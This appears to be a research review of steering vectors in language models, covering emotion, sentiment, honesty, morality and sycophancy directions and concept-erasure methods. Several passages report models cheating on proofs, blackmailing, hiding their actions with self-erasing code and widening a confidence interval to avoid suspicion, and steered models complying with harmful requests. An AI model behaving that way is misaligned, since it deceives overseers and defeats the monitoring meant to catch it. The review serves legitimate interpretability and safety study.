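Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) covered a wider range of conduct in an earlier evaluation, *Psychological Steering in LLMs*. They compared ways of giving four models an emotion or a personality trait, then tested the trustworthiness of steered versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

Adding a vector at two middle layers produced the intended emotion in about 75 per cent of open-ended answers, and fluency fell from 5.0 to 4.3 out of 5. Including emotional examples in the prompt worked better, producing the intended emotion in 87 per cent of answers with a fluency of 4.6. Stronger steering at every layer raised the rate to 92 per cent but reduced fluency to 2.4.

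Both joy and anger made Llama less likely to correct a false claim in a user's question. In other respects the two emotions differed:

- Joy increased bias and agreement with stereotypes, made the model less careful about privacy and weakened its safeguards against harmful requests.
- Anger made its language more toxic but had little effect on bias, and it leaked slightly less private information.

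The team suggests that a model steered toward anger protects information better because it gives shorter answers and refuses more often. Emotion steering also made the model worse at judging whether acts were ethical.

Personality steering had side effects too. Making a model more agreeable increased its agreement with stereotypes, and making it more conscientious reduced its toxicity. Some effects depended on the method, such as better privacy awareness when a prompt asked for openness.

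These results are again evidence against the idea that pleasant emotions improve a model's conduct, since steering toward joy did more damage than steering toward anger on several tests. But the comparison is with an unsteered model, and steering also made the text less fluent, so some of the loss in factual correction and ethical judgement could come from general disruption. Steering along random directions until fluency fell by the same amount would help to show how much.

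### Emotion or situation?

Peiris offers a rival explanation for the Anthropic results. The directions may represent features of the situation, such as how few options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a direction found from stories about desperate characters would partly represent having no good options left. Steering along it would make Claude act as if it had none, whether or not anything like an emotion was involved.

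One of Anthropic's examples fits this interpretation. A user writes that they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams increased the "terrified" reading in later layers, although the user expressed only relief. Sofroniew and colleagues say the increase reflects the model's assessment of the situation.

Peiris's main evidence comes from the report on Mythos Preview:

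- Steering towards "paranoia", an emotion, and "perfectionist", a personality trait, both made the model deliberate more and destroy less. Both could make a situation look as though it calls for care.
- When the model tried to prove something unprovable, its "desperate" reading rose, then fell once it settled on a trivial trick. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented a proof that was wrong.

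Peiris also notes that Sonnet 4.5 cheated more when Anthropic steered it towards "desperate", though its text stayed composed. Steering it away from "calm" also increased cheating, but its text then included outbursts in capital letters.

The emotional interpretation could still be right, because people also feel relieved when they wrongly think they have solved a problem, and desperate people can cheat without looking agitated.

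Peiris proposes distinguishing the two interpretations by comparing sparse-autoencoder features with emotion readings from the same episodes. Mythos Preview hid its actions in two cases, once with code that erased itself and once by widening a confidence interval to avoid suspicion. Anthropic reported that features for concealment and manipulation were active in these episodes, but did not report emotion readings. If the emotion readings were flat, the representations that matter for concealment would lie outside the emotion directions. A second test would check whether features for reward hacking become active before the "desperate" reading rises when the model cheats. No published study appears to have run either test, although Peiris suggests that Anthropic may already have the results.

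Flat readings would mean that monitoring a model's emotions could miss deliberate concealment. Desperation could still play a part in blackmail, since different kinds of misconduct can have different causes. The timing test is also inconclusive, because in people a situation normally comes before the emotion it provokes. A better test would vary the situation and the emotion independently, using stories about calm characters who have no way out and desperate characters who have plenty of options.

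*AIPsy-Affect* (2026) reports that probes in six models perfectly separated 96 emotional scenes with no emotion words from 96 neutral ones. The models therefore detect more than vocabulary, but the scenes convey emotion through situations and behaviour, so a probe that detects situations rather than emotion could separate them just as well.

*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating an outcome from its context. In its text-based maze, an unavoidable wind carries the model's character to a tile that adds or subtracts 15 points. In half of the episodes, a message announces the destination three moves earlier. For Qwen3 4B, a direction that separated good from bad outcomes scored an AUROC of 0.83 in announced episodes but only 0.58 in unannounced ones, although the model's input showed the same score change in both. The apparent valence direction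 also depended on whether the outcome had been announced.

The team also tested adding and removing the direction. Adding it changed 3.8 per cent of moves, while control directions changed at most 1 per cent. But a bad announcement changed about 41 per cent of moves, and removing the direction barely reduced the difference in behaviour after good and bad announcements. The direction could therefore influence the model's behaviour, but it wasn't what normally drove it. After further training on mazes, the model relied on the direction more, and removing it at three layers reduced the difference by 19 per cent, compared with 2 per cent before the training.

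Steering against desperation reduced blackmail to zero, but this does not show that desperation caused the unsteered model to blackmail in 22 per cent of runs. Ablating the direction would be a better test, because it removes the direction instead of pushing against it. Models can also behave differently when their emotion readings are similar. In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), an impersonal version of a relational message produced readings similar to the original's on seven of eight emotion probes, but behaviour stayed at baseline.

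The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross argue that Anthropic probably found representations of emotional concepts rather than working emotions. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and changes motivation, and they claim that nothing comparable happens in Claude. That claim goes beyond the evidence, because a transformer's attention depends on its activations, so steering could change what it attends to. Whether the states should be called emotions matters less here than whether steering them changes conduct, and Goldenberg and Gross accept that it does.

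### Emotions in the prompt

Emotional wording can also change a model's moral judgements without steering. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added an emotion to descriptions of acts, such as "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy". They changed the prompt rather than editing the activations directly, so their results cannot show what an emotion direction does.

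Seven models rated 4,678 morally contested situations from 1 (a clear violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable). Four people rated 100 of them. The table gives the average change from the version with no added emotion:

| Rater | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3 30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
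| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 |

The team also used 1,008 claims about what someone deserves, grouped in fours, with two reasonable and two unreasonable claims in each group. Adding a negative emotion made Llama 3.1 8B rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 20 per cent of groups. It had the same effect on GPT-5.1 in 3 per cent. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, bad grammar and cheap objects did not affect Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings, so emotional wording seems to interfere with moral judgement more than grammar or price does.

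Remorse made acts more acceptable and relief made them less so, so valence does not explain all of the changes. These two shifts are reasonable if remorse suggests that the person recognizes a wrong and relief suggests that they expected to be caught. Some versions also gave the emotion as a motive ("Out of compassion"), which can properly change how one judges an act, so not every shift is an error.

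Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the models' pattern, but the comparison is limited. Only four people gave ratings, and each saw all three versions of a situation, while the models rated each version separately. On average, both kinds of emotion slightly raised people's ratings of acceptability, a pattern that also appeared in GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 30B.

### How much of an emotion direction is sentiment?

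Even when steering along an emotion direction changes conduct, the cause may be ordinary sentiment. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, measured the overlap in two small Qwen2.5 models. They found directions for eight emotions and, separately, a sentiment direction from texts labelled positive or negative. They then calculated how much of the sentiment direction lies in the space that the emotion directions span:

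coverage = |P d|² / |d|²

where d is the sentiment direction and P d is the part of it inside the emotion space. For tweets, after cleaning the emotion directions as Anthropic did, coverage was 67 per cent in the smaller model and 63 per cent in the larger. Random spaces of the same size covered about 1 per cent or less. For film reviews, coverage was 41 to 50 per cent.

Most of the overlap on tweets comes from valence. Subtracting the average of the four negative emotion directions from the average of the four positive ones gives a valence direction, and its cosine with the sentiment direction was 0.72 in the smaller model. Squaring this gives 0.51, so valence alone accounts for 51 of the 67 percentage points. Before cleaning, the cosine was only 0.08, because a single dominant component hid the overlap. Cleaning removed that component, which explained over 99 per cent of the variance in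 neutral text in these models.

The two directions also had similar effects on tweets. When Khan and colleagues steered with vectors 5 per cent as long as each activation, the cleaned valence direction changed the smaller model's preference for "positive" over "negative" as a tweet's label by 0.393, and the sentiment direction changed it by 0.398. The sentiment direction had a clearly larger effect on film reviews. Removing the emotion space reduced accuracy on tweets by 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points more than removing random components of matched size. On film reviews, the extra loss was smaller and not significant after correction for multiple tests. The team concludes that the results do not establish that the mechanism is specific to emotion.

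To show that desperation in particular makes a model cheat, a researcher would therefore need to remove the sentiment component from the desperation direction and check whether steering with it still increases cheating. Steering with a sentiment vector of the same length would be a useful comparison. Sentiment probably doesn't explain all of Claude's behaviour, because anger and desperation had different effects on blackmail at high steering strengths, although both are unpleasant.

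## Does steering honesty or morality shift other behaviour?

Steering a model towards honesty or morality can change other behaviour, but the side effects vary widely between models and methods. Researchers have measured moral judgement after steering against hallucination, and bias after steering towards morality. Few have run the most direct test, which is to check whether an honesty direction changes moral judgements unrelated to honesty.

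### One recipe for many concepts

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used the same basic method to extract directions for truthfulness, honesty, morality, power, emotion and several other concepts. For a concept such as morality, they used a template to ask the model how much of the concept each example contained, and recorded the activation at the last token. They then calculated the differences between pairs of activations and took the direction along which these differences varied most. Between 5 and 128 examples were usually enough. For honesty, they told the model to be honest or dishonest and compared its activations on the same true statements.

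"Representation Engineering" distinguishes honesty, which means asserting what one believes, from truthfulness, which means not asserting falsehoods. A model that makes a sincere mistake is therefore honest but not truthful. The paper's strongest honesty intervention raised the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 35.9 to 54.0 per cent.

The team tested a few effects of one concept on another:

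- Steering towards happiness made the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 comply with harmful instructions 100 per cent of the time. Without steering, or with steering towards sadness, it never complied.
- Subtracting a direction found from racial stereotypes also made the model avoid assumptions about gender and occupation. The team took this as evidence of a unified representation of bias.
- In text-based games, training the 7-billion-parameter model away from immorality and power-seeking lowered its immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5 and its power score from 106.2 to 100.0. Because the team targeted both at once, the result can't show whether changing one affects the other.

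The main experiments do not steer honesty and measure morality, or steer morality and measure honesty. Zou and colleagues also tested a utility direction, which represents how good a situation is for the person in it. They used it to steer the model's continuations of short scenarios, then scored the continuations with a sentiment classifier. This test could not separate utility from sentiment, because a direction that only made the text more cheerful would also have passed.

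### Measuring side effects

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured side effects much more systematically. In their main experiments, they steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to refuse less, hallucinate less and show less bias. They tested each steered model on 18 datasets covering behaviours such as sycophancy, reasoning, truthfulness, commonsense morality and political opinion.

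If y is the unsteered score on a dataset and y′ the steered score, both between 0 and 1, the effectiveness of steering is the average over the target datasets of

(y′ − y) / (1 − y)

which is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. Entanglement is the typical size of the change on all the other datasets:

E = √[(1/N) Σ (y′ − y)²]

where N is the number of those datasets. If three scores change by +3, −4 and 0 percentage points, for example, entanglement is √(25/3), or about 2.9 points. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out. It also means that the score cannot be negative, so even random changes in answers increase it.

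The table gives entanglement in percentage points for some groups of datasets. The morality column excludes political opinions.

| Steering target | Truthfulness and faithful rephrasing | Commonsense morality | Social behaviour | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less refusal | 6.6 | 9.7 | 12.9 | 0.9 |
| Less hallucination | 3.1 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| Less bias | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 0.8 |

Changes for the worse made up 84 per cent of the total squared change. The main exception was in the first column, where most of the change from suppressing refusal was an improvement. The effects also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Suppressing refusal severely damaged moral judgement in Llama but barely affected it in Qwen. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

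Siu and colleagues measured truthfulness but never steered it. The closest behaviour they did steer was hallucination. One of their hallucination tests gives the model a passage that contradicts what it learned in training, and marks an answer correct if it follows the passage. A vector that improves this score may therefore make the model more faithful to its input but less truthful. The vector's effect on moral judgement is only weak evidence of what steering with a truth direction would do.

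### Steering towards morality

Siu and colleagues also steered the same models towards correct answers on commonsense moral dilemmas. Qwen barely improved, Gemma improved moderately, and Llama improved by up to 21.2 per cent. With two of the methods, Llama also less often contradicted the text it was given, but it made more unsupported factual claims and showed more implicit and explicit bias. The team calls this counterintuitive, since one would expect a more moral model to be less biased.

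The result is less surprising if the direction does not represent moral goodness. One of the two methods, ACE, gives every activation the same component along the direction, so the direction can no longer distinguish right acts from wrong ones at that layer. If moral accuracy still rises, the direction probably carried something that interfered with the answers, such as a tendency to prefer one option. The other method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), adds the same vector for every prompt, so it also cannot supply information about which acts are wrong. A change in how readily the model gives certain answers could also affect the explicit bias test, which measures whether the model agrees with toxic statements about groups of people.

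Other experiments on moral steering found smaller or more specific effects. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) steered models along directions for three kinds of moral context: consequences, emotions and relationships. Stronger steering reduced accuracy on other tasks, but only by 1 to 3 percentage points. On the commonsense part of the ETHICS benchmark, accuracy was highest under strong positive steering for all three directions.

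In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) gave a model a character with a morally good, neutral or bad past, then asked it to choose what the character would do in an unrelated situation. In one situation, the character receives €30 by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. Steering along the difference between activations for good and neutral pasts could make the choice more or less moral. To help separate morality from general favourability, they also tested a direction based on pasts that were favourable but had nothing to do with morality, which had a weaker effect.

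This suggests that something more specific than pleasantness affected the choices. But the team chose the layer and token position partly because the non-moral alternative had less effect there. They ran the final test on separate examples, so the result isn't circular. Still, moral and non-moral favourability might be harder to separate at other layers.

### Methods and conditions

No method in *SteeringSafety* was best for every target. ACE and a second method that removes a difference of means worked best against refusal and also had the best ratios of effectiveness to entanglement for that target, from 4.6 to 9.7. For hallucination, most ratios were below 1. The method from Zou and colleagues had ratios above 7 for bias in Gemma and Qwen, even though it reduced bias only slightly.

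This comes partly from how the benchmark defines the ratio. Suppose steering raises a score from 90 to 92 per cent and changes other scores by 2 points on average. Effectiveness is the gain divided by the largest possible gain, or 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. Entanglement is 0.02, so the ratio is 10, even though the intended and unintended changes are the same size. A rise from 50 to 52 per cent would give a ratio of only 2. Since the models already did well on the bias tests, the high ratios there are not very impressive.

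Side effects also depend on how strictly researchers limit the steering. By default, Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination was more effective, but entanglement with other behaviours often more than doubled.

They also tried conditional steering, which adds the vector only when a prompt's activations are similar enough to those of prompts from the target task. For refusal, this was as effective as unfiltered steering but had side effects close to those of filtered steering. It worked less well for bias, because the bias prompts were so similar to ordinary instructions that the method often added the vector when it shouldn't have. Even with conditional steering, one intervention against hallucination made Llama more biased and less accurate about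 morality.

Conditional steering is useful in practice, but its success does not show that a model represents two concepts separately. A vector that mixes honesty and morality will have no effect on a moral test if the system switches it off whenever a moral question appears. The vector would still change both honesty and morality on a question that involves both.

### Separating kinds of agreement

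Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, present some of the best evidence that related behaviours can be steered separately. They studied agreement with a user's false claim, agreement with a true claim, and excessive praise of the user. They used arithmetic questions and simple facts that the model already knew, and included every combination of true or false claims, with or without praise.

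In Qwen3 30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with cosines below 0.2.

The team measured how selective steering was at each layer:

s = change in the target behaviour / max(1, largest change in another behaviour)

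with both changes in percentage points. The minimum of 1 keeps tiny side effects from producing enormous ratios. The table shows the average change in the target behaviour, followed by the average of the largest side effects, across all layers.

| Model | False agreement | True agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
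| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

Steering changed the target behaviour by at least 3 points, with a selectivity of at least 3, in between 11 and 63 per cent of layers, depending on the model and behaviour.

The results are convincing for praise. Agreement with false claims was almost zero without steering, so it had room to rise, but steering towards praise had little effect on it in the Qwen models. The results are weaker for the two kinds of agreement. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. If it had just one agreement direction, steering up would increase only false agreement, because true agreement was already at its maximum, and steering down would reduce only true agreement, because false agreement was already near zero. The team steered in these two ways, so a single shared direction could also produce results that look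 selective.

A harder test, using questions from TruthfulQA, partly avoids this problem. The unsteered model agreed with misinformation in 49.8 per cent of its outputs and correctly agreed with true claims in only 6.2 per cent. Selectivity was 4.5 for false agreement and 2.9 for true agreement, so the separation was weaker but still visible. In conversations where a user keeps pressing a false belief, steering with the false-agreement direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the true-agreement direction. But the two directions increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10.

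The directions for true and false agreement may separate because the model also represents whether the answer is true. Let the first coordinate represent agreement with the user and the second the truth of the answer. True agreement is then (1, 1), false agreement is (1, −1), and the two ways of disagreeing are (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). If all four are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three cases from each kind of agreement gives directions proportional to (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. In early layers, before the model represents the answer's truth, the second coordinate is zero and both directions become (1, 0). This would explain why the cosine starts near 1 and falls towards 0. On this account, the model represents agreement and truth separately and has no additional representation of sycophantic agreement.

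### Removing a side effect

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) made steering vectors for power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (a model's willingness to let people correct it). All three vectors could also make models more likely to comply with harmful requests, and they tried to remove this unwanted effect.

They ablated the steering vector itself instead of the model's activations. For each vector, they searched for the direction whose removal best restored the model's refusals, subject to two limits. The new vector had to produce nearly the same intended behaviour as the old one, and the model could not refuse harmless requests more often. Whenever a candidate broke a limit, the method increased the penalty for breaking it.

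The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests in adversarial tests, as a percentage.

| Intervention | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original steering vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Vector without the known refusal direction | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Vector without the learned direction | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Removing the direction usually associated with refusal reduced the side effect only a little, while removing the learned direction eliminated almost all of it. Li and Kasneci report that the intended behaviour stayed largely intact. At least for these vectors, then, the side effect was not essential to the intended effect.

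In the Qwen models, compliance fell below its unsteered level, so the corrected vector must be increasing refusal. This can happen because the training objective rewards refusals beyond the original level. The team chose the three behaviours that were easiest to steer, and behaviours that are harder to steer might also be harder to preserve.

A researcher could use the same approach for honesty and morality by looking for a direction to remove from an honesty vector so that the vector still improves factual answers but no longer changes moral judgements. If no such direction existed, that would be better evidence of a close connection than a side effect from a single uncorrected vector is.

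### Does crosstalk show a shared representation?

Siu and colleagues hypothesize that models may fit many concepts into fewer dimensions, so that steering one concept also moves others. There are at least three other explanations for this crosstalk.

Strong steering may change behaviour only because it damages the model. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tested this by comparing vectors that reduce sycophancy with random vectors of the same size. They measured sycophancy as the log-odds of choosing the answer that matched the user's opinion. In Gemma 2 27B, random vectors lowered this by only 0.15 on average, clearly less than the sycophancy-reducing vectors did. In Qwen3 32B, random vectors lowered it by 0.76 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91, and the sycophancy-reducing vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations larger. One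 vector at high strength made Qwen repeat "the truth that is the truth". Unsteered Qwen sided with the user 84 per cent of the time, so damage that made its answers more random would look like a reduction in sycophancy.

Damage probably does not explain everything in *SteeringSafety*, because reasoning scores hardly changed while moral judgement did. But the benchmark has no random-vector control.

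The examples used to find a direction may also mix traits. For instance, the honest characters in a set of stories may also be kinder. Siu and colleagues reduced one such overlap by removing hate speech and stereotyping from the prompts for their refusal direction. Zou and colleagues found that a racial bias direction also reduces gender bias. This could have a similar cause, since contrasting stereotypes with their opposites may capture stereotyping in general.

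Finally, a test may measure several behaviours at once. In the sycophancy test in *SteeringSafety*, an AI grader judges whether the model shows "even slight dishonesty" to reinforce a user's views. Steering towards honesty should improve that score by definition, whether or not honesty and sycophancy share a direction. Scores for social behaviour are also fairly noisy because each test has only about 110 prompts, so one changed response moves the score by 0.9 points.

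Two vectors can have the same effect without pointing the same way, as Braun and colleagues also found. Kelkar and colleagues steered models with vectors for the roles of sceptic, judge and devil's advocate, which other researchers had made without any data about sycophancy. On average, these vectors reduced sycophancy by 68 per cent as much as a purpose-built sycophancy vector in Gemma, and by 98 per cent as much in Qwen. Yet their cosines with that vector were all below 0.17 in absolute value. With the sceptic or judge vector, Qwen still responded correctly to all 16 true and false factual claims it was tested on, so it had not simply started to contradict everything. However, the test was small, and an AI model graded the answers.

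Control questions can help detect general disruption. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) added 40 questions that honesty steering should not affect, such as arithmetic and the model's favourite colour, and counted how many answers changed. The same design could include moral questions unrelated to honesty, such as whether it is wrong to kick a dog.

### Is there a direction to steer?

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) raise the more basic doubt that some apparent directions may be noise. They asked Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B trivia questions, then challenged the answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?". Qwen switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 41.8 per cent of cases, and Llama in 43.1 per cent. The researchers then looked in the activations just before the second reply for a direction that would predict whether the model would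 give in.

In a pilot with 52 episodes, a difference of means seemed to work, with an AUROC of 0.81. But the researchers had tested it on the same examples they used to find it. Their validation protocol adds four safeguards:

1. Leave out all the episodes for one question, find the direction from the others, and test it on the omitted question.
2. Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, to see what score meaningless labels produce.
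3. Run the same procedure on a property that the activations certainly contain, in this case whether the user challenged the answer.
4. Set the minimum acceptable score in advance. They chose 0.70.

With more data and these safeguards, Qwen's best score was 0.582, just above the threshold from shuffled labels, and Llama's was 0.548, below it. The control property scored 1.000 in both models, so the method could find a strong direction when there was one.

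A simple calculation shows how noise can produce such a convincing pilot result. Suppose the activations are pure noise spread evenly over D dimensions, with n examples in each class. A difference of means tested on its own training examples will have an AUROC of roughly

Φ(√(D/n))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At the layer Aamir and Bin Adil selected, the score was 0.79 with 26 examples in each class, which fits D = 17. The full sample had 143 and 212 examples, equivalent to about 171 in each class. The formula then predicts 0.62, which is the score they found. Most of the apparent signal in the pilot could therefore have been noise.

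They leave open the possibility that models represent giving in, since larger models, later tokens or combinations of directions might reveal such a representation. When the direction failed the test, they did not try steering with it. That may be too strict, because how well a direction detects something does not always predict how well it steers the model. Zou and colleagues found, for example, that steering with their most accurate direction for detecting utility hardly changed the model's behaviour.

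Several of the stronger results already meet some of these standards. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared their directions with a random-label baseline and tested steering on new examples, and Zou and colleagues' honesty direction was over 90 per cent accurate on held-out examples. But a direction could pass the whole protocol and still mix two concepts if the training and test questions share a confound. A test of crosstalk between honesty and morality would therefore also need a design that varies the two independently, and steering weak enough that random vectors change neither.

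## Can sentiment be erased while truth and morality stay intact?

If a model stores sentiment separately from truth and morality, removing all trace of sentiment from its activations should leave the other two readable. Nobody appears to have published that test, although methods for erasing a concept are well developed. The mathematics of these methods implies that an eraser fitted to examples in which truth and sentiment are correlated will also damage the model's representation of truth, even if the model stores the two separately.

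### What an eraser would have to remove

In 2023, Tigges and colleagues looked for a sentiment direction using film reviews built from a template, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it." Five methods, including difference of means and logistic regression, gave similar directions. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.73 to 0.99.

The team then ablated a sentiment direction at every token and layer of Pythia-2.8B, replacing the component along that direction with its average value. They tested this on one-sentence film reviews that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100 to 62 per cent. Guessing gives 50, so the model lost 76 per cent of its accuracy above chance. Random directions changed accuracy by less than one point. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024),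 the published version of the study, reports a fall to 57 per cent on longer IMDb reviews.

Much of the effect came from punctuation. Ablating the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82 per cent. Replacing the whole activation at each comma with an average lowered it to 81, so the sentiment direction accounted for nearly everything the commas contributed to the task. In short stories about people who love or hate parties, the full stops mattered more as more irrelevant text followed each statement of preference. With 22 tokens of such text, the full stops had 1.15 times as much influence on the model's answer as the words before them. Marks and Tegmark found truth represented at the full stop too, so erasing sentiment would require altering the same activations that a truth probe uses.

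A single direction probably doesn't capture all of sentiment. The model still did better than chance after the ablation, and Tigges and colleagues suspect that the direction could be split into more specific ones. They also found a separate direction for whether a word is emotionally charged, either positively or negatively, and erasing the axis from unpleasant to pleasant would leave it in place.

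Later work suggests that sentiment is spread across layers as well as tokens. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The probes distinguished positive from negative reviews best in the middle layers, but distinguished six specific emotions best in the early ones. Probes on the last token were often not the most accurate. In the largest model, the best emotion probe combined all the tokens at the first layer and was 87 per cent accurate, compared with 69 per cent for the best probe on the last token. Since the first layer adds little context to each token, that probe may mostly recognize emotional vocabulary.

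Venkatesh (2026) reports in *Negative Before Positive* that bad news has its largest effect in earlier layers than good news does. He gave three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters sentences such as "I just got rejected from my dream PhD program today", along with a good version about being accepted and a neutral one about receiving an email. He then copied activations from the good or bad version into the neutral one, a layer at a time, and recorded which layer changed the model's response most. The effect of bad news peaked 14 to 27 per cent of the way through the model, and that of good news 53 to 66 per cent. The early peak for bad news is meaningful only if the comparison uses the absolute size of the change. Bad news lowers the score that Venkatesh uses, so the layer with the highest signed change would be the one where copying had the least effect.

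### Three ways to erase a concept

The simplest method is ablation, which removes a single direction r from the activation x: x′ = x − r(r · x). The concept may also be stored in other directions, though. If a model stores sentiment twice, as (s, s), a probe might use only the first copy, and removing that probe's direction would leave the second intact. Truth seems to have this kind of redundancy. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a probe for truthfulness and then a second probe orthogonal to it, and the second still did better than chance.

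Iterative nullspace projection, a method from 2020, repeats the first one. A researcher trains a probe, projects out its direction, trains a new probe on what is left, and continues until no probe works. After k rounds,

x′ = (I − r_k r_kᵀ) ⋯ (I − r₂r₂ᵀ)(I − r₁r₁ᵀ) x

where I leaves a vector unchanged and r₁ to r_k are the directions of the successive probes. This can remove far more than the concept. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, used it to erase 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the language model BERT. Twenty rounds removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

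Their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), needed to remove only 17 dimensions. It uses the formula

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average activation. W whitens the activations, P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. For a concept with two values, such as pleasant and unpleasant, this simplifies to

x′ = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

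where δ is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The fraction is a linear estimate of how pleasant the text is, and the formula moves the activation back along the difference of means by that amount.

The guarantee rests on a proof by Belrose and colleagues that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. This holds for any convex loss, which includes the losses normally used to train linear probes. With such a loss, a classifier's average loss on a class is at least as high as its loss on that class's average activation. If the averages are all the same, the classifier's output is the same at each of them, and always guessing that output does at least as well as the classifier.

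For a concept with two values, projecting out the difference of means gives the same guarantee as LEACE, because it also makes the two averages equal. But LEACE changes the activations as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance. This holds under every standard way of measuring distance, so the objection that the plain cosine depends on an arbitrary choice of scale does not apply to LEACE.

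### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers linear classifiers on the data used to fit the eraser. Suppose pleasant sentences are at 2 or −2 on some axis, equally often, and unpleasant ones are at 1 or −1, also equally often. Both groups average zero, so no linear probe can beat a constant guess, but distance from zero still separates the groups perfectly. A language model's later layers are nonlinear and could use such a pattern.

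In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to erase attributes such as high cheekbones from four image models' representations of celebrity photographs. A linear probe then scored an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is chance, on the data used to fit the eraser, as the theorem requires. On photographs of other people, the average was 0.54 to 0.55 for linear probes and 0.86 to 0.90 for small neural networks. Language models may differ, but a probe scoring at chance on the fitting data is no evidence that the concept is gone.

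Later layers can also rebuild the concept. If a researcher erases sentiment at the full stop, attention can copy it again from an earlier word such as "horrible". Belrose and colleagues therefore fit an eraser to the first layer, run the altered activations through to the second, fit another eraser there, and so on through every layer.

They tried this on part of speech and measured the damage by the number of bits a model needs to predict each byte of text. Erasing part of speech from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA raised this figure from 0.69 to 1.73 bits, while erasing random dimensions left it at 0.69. An older eraser that ignores correlations between the entries of an activation raised it to 3.24. Some of the damage from erasing a concept therefore comes from the method, and a crude eraser could make sentiment look more important to truth than it is.

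Finally, equal averages over all the data do not guarantee equal averages within a group. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then used the edited representations to predict people's professions. Accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The classifier recognized some professions more often for one gender than the other, and the typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the team refitted the classifier to the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158. No linear classifier could predict gender across the whole dataset, but differences between men and women in the same profession could remain.

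### Erasure when truth and sentiment are correlated

The same problem appears when a researcher erases sentiment from statements in which it is correlated with truth. In the toy model, without noise, each activation is simply (t, s), the statement's truth and sentiment values. Let their correlation again be 0.6. The sentiment coordinate obviously predicts sentiment, but so does the truth coordinate, because 80 per cent of true statements are pleasant. To make sentiment unpredictable, LEACE has to remove part of both:

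(t, s) − s(0.6, 1) = (t − 0.6s, 0)

The table compares the remaining truth coordinate with what is left if the researcher fits the eraser to a crossed design.

| Statement | Eraser fitted at ρ = 0.6 | Eraser fitted to a crossed design |
|---|---|---|
| True and pleasant | 0.4 | 1 |
| True and unpleasant | 1.6 | 1 |
| False and pleasant | −1.6 | −1 |
| False and unpleasant | −0.4 | −1 |

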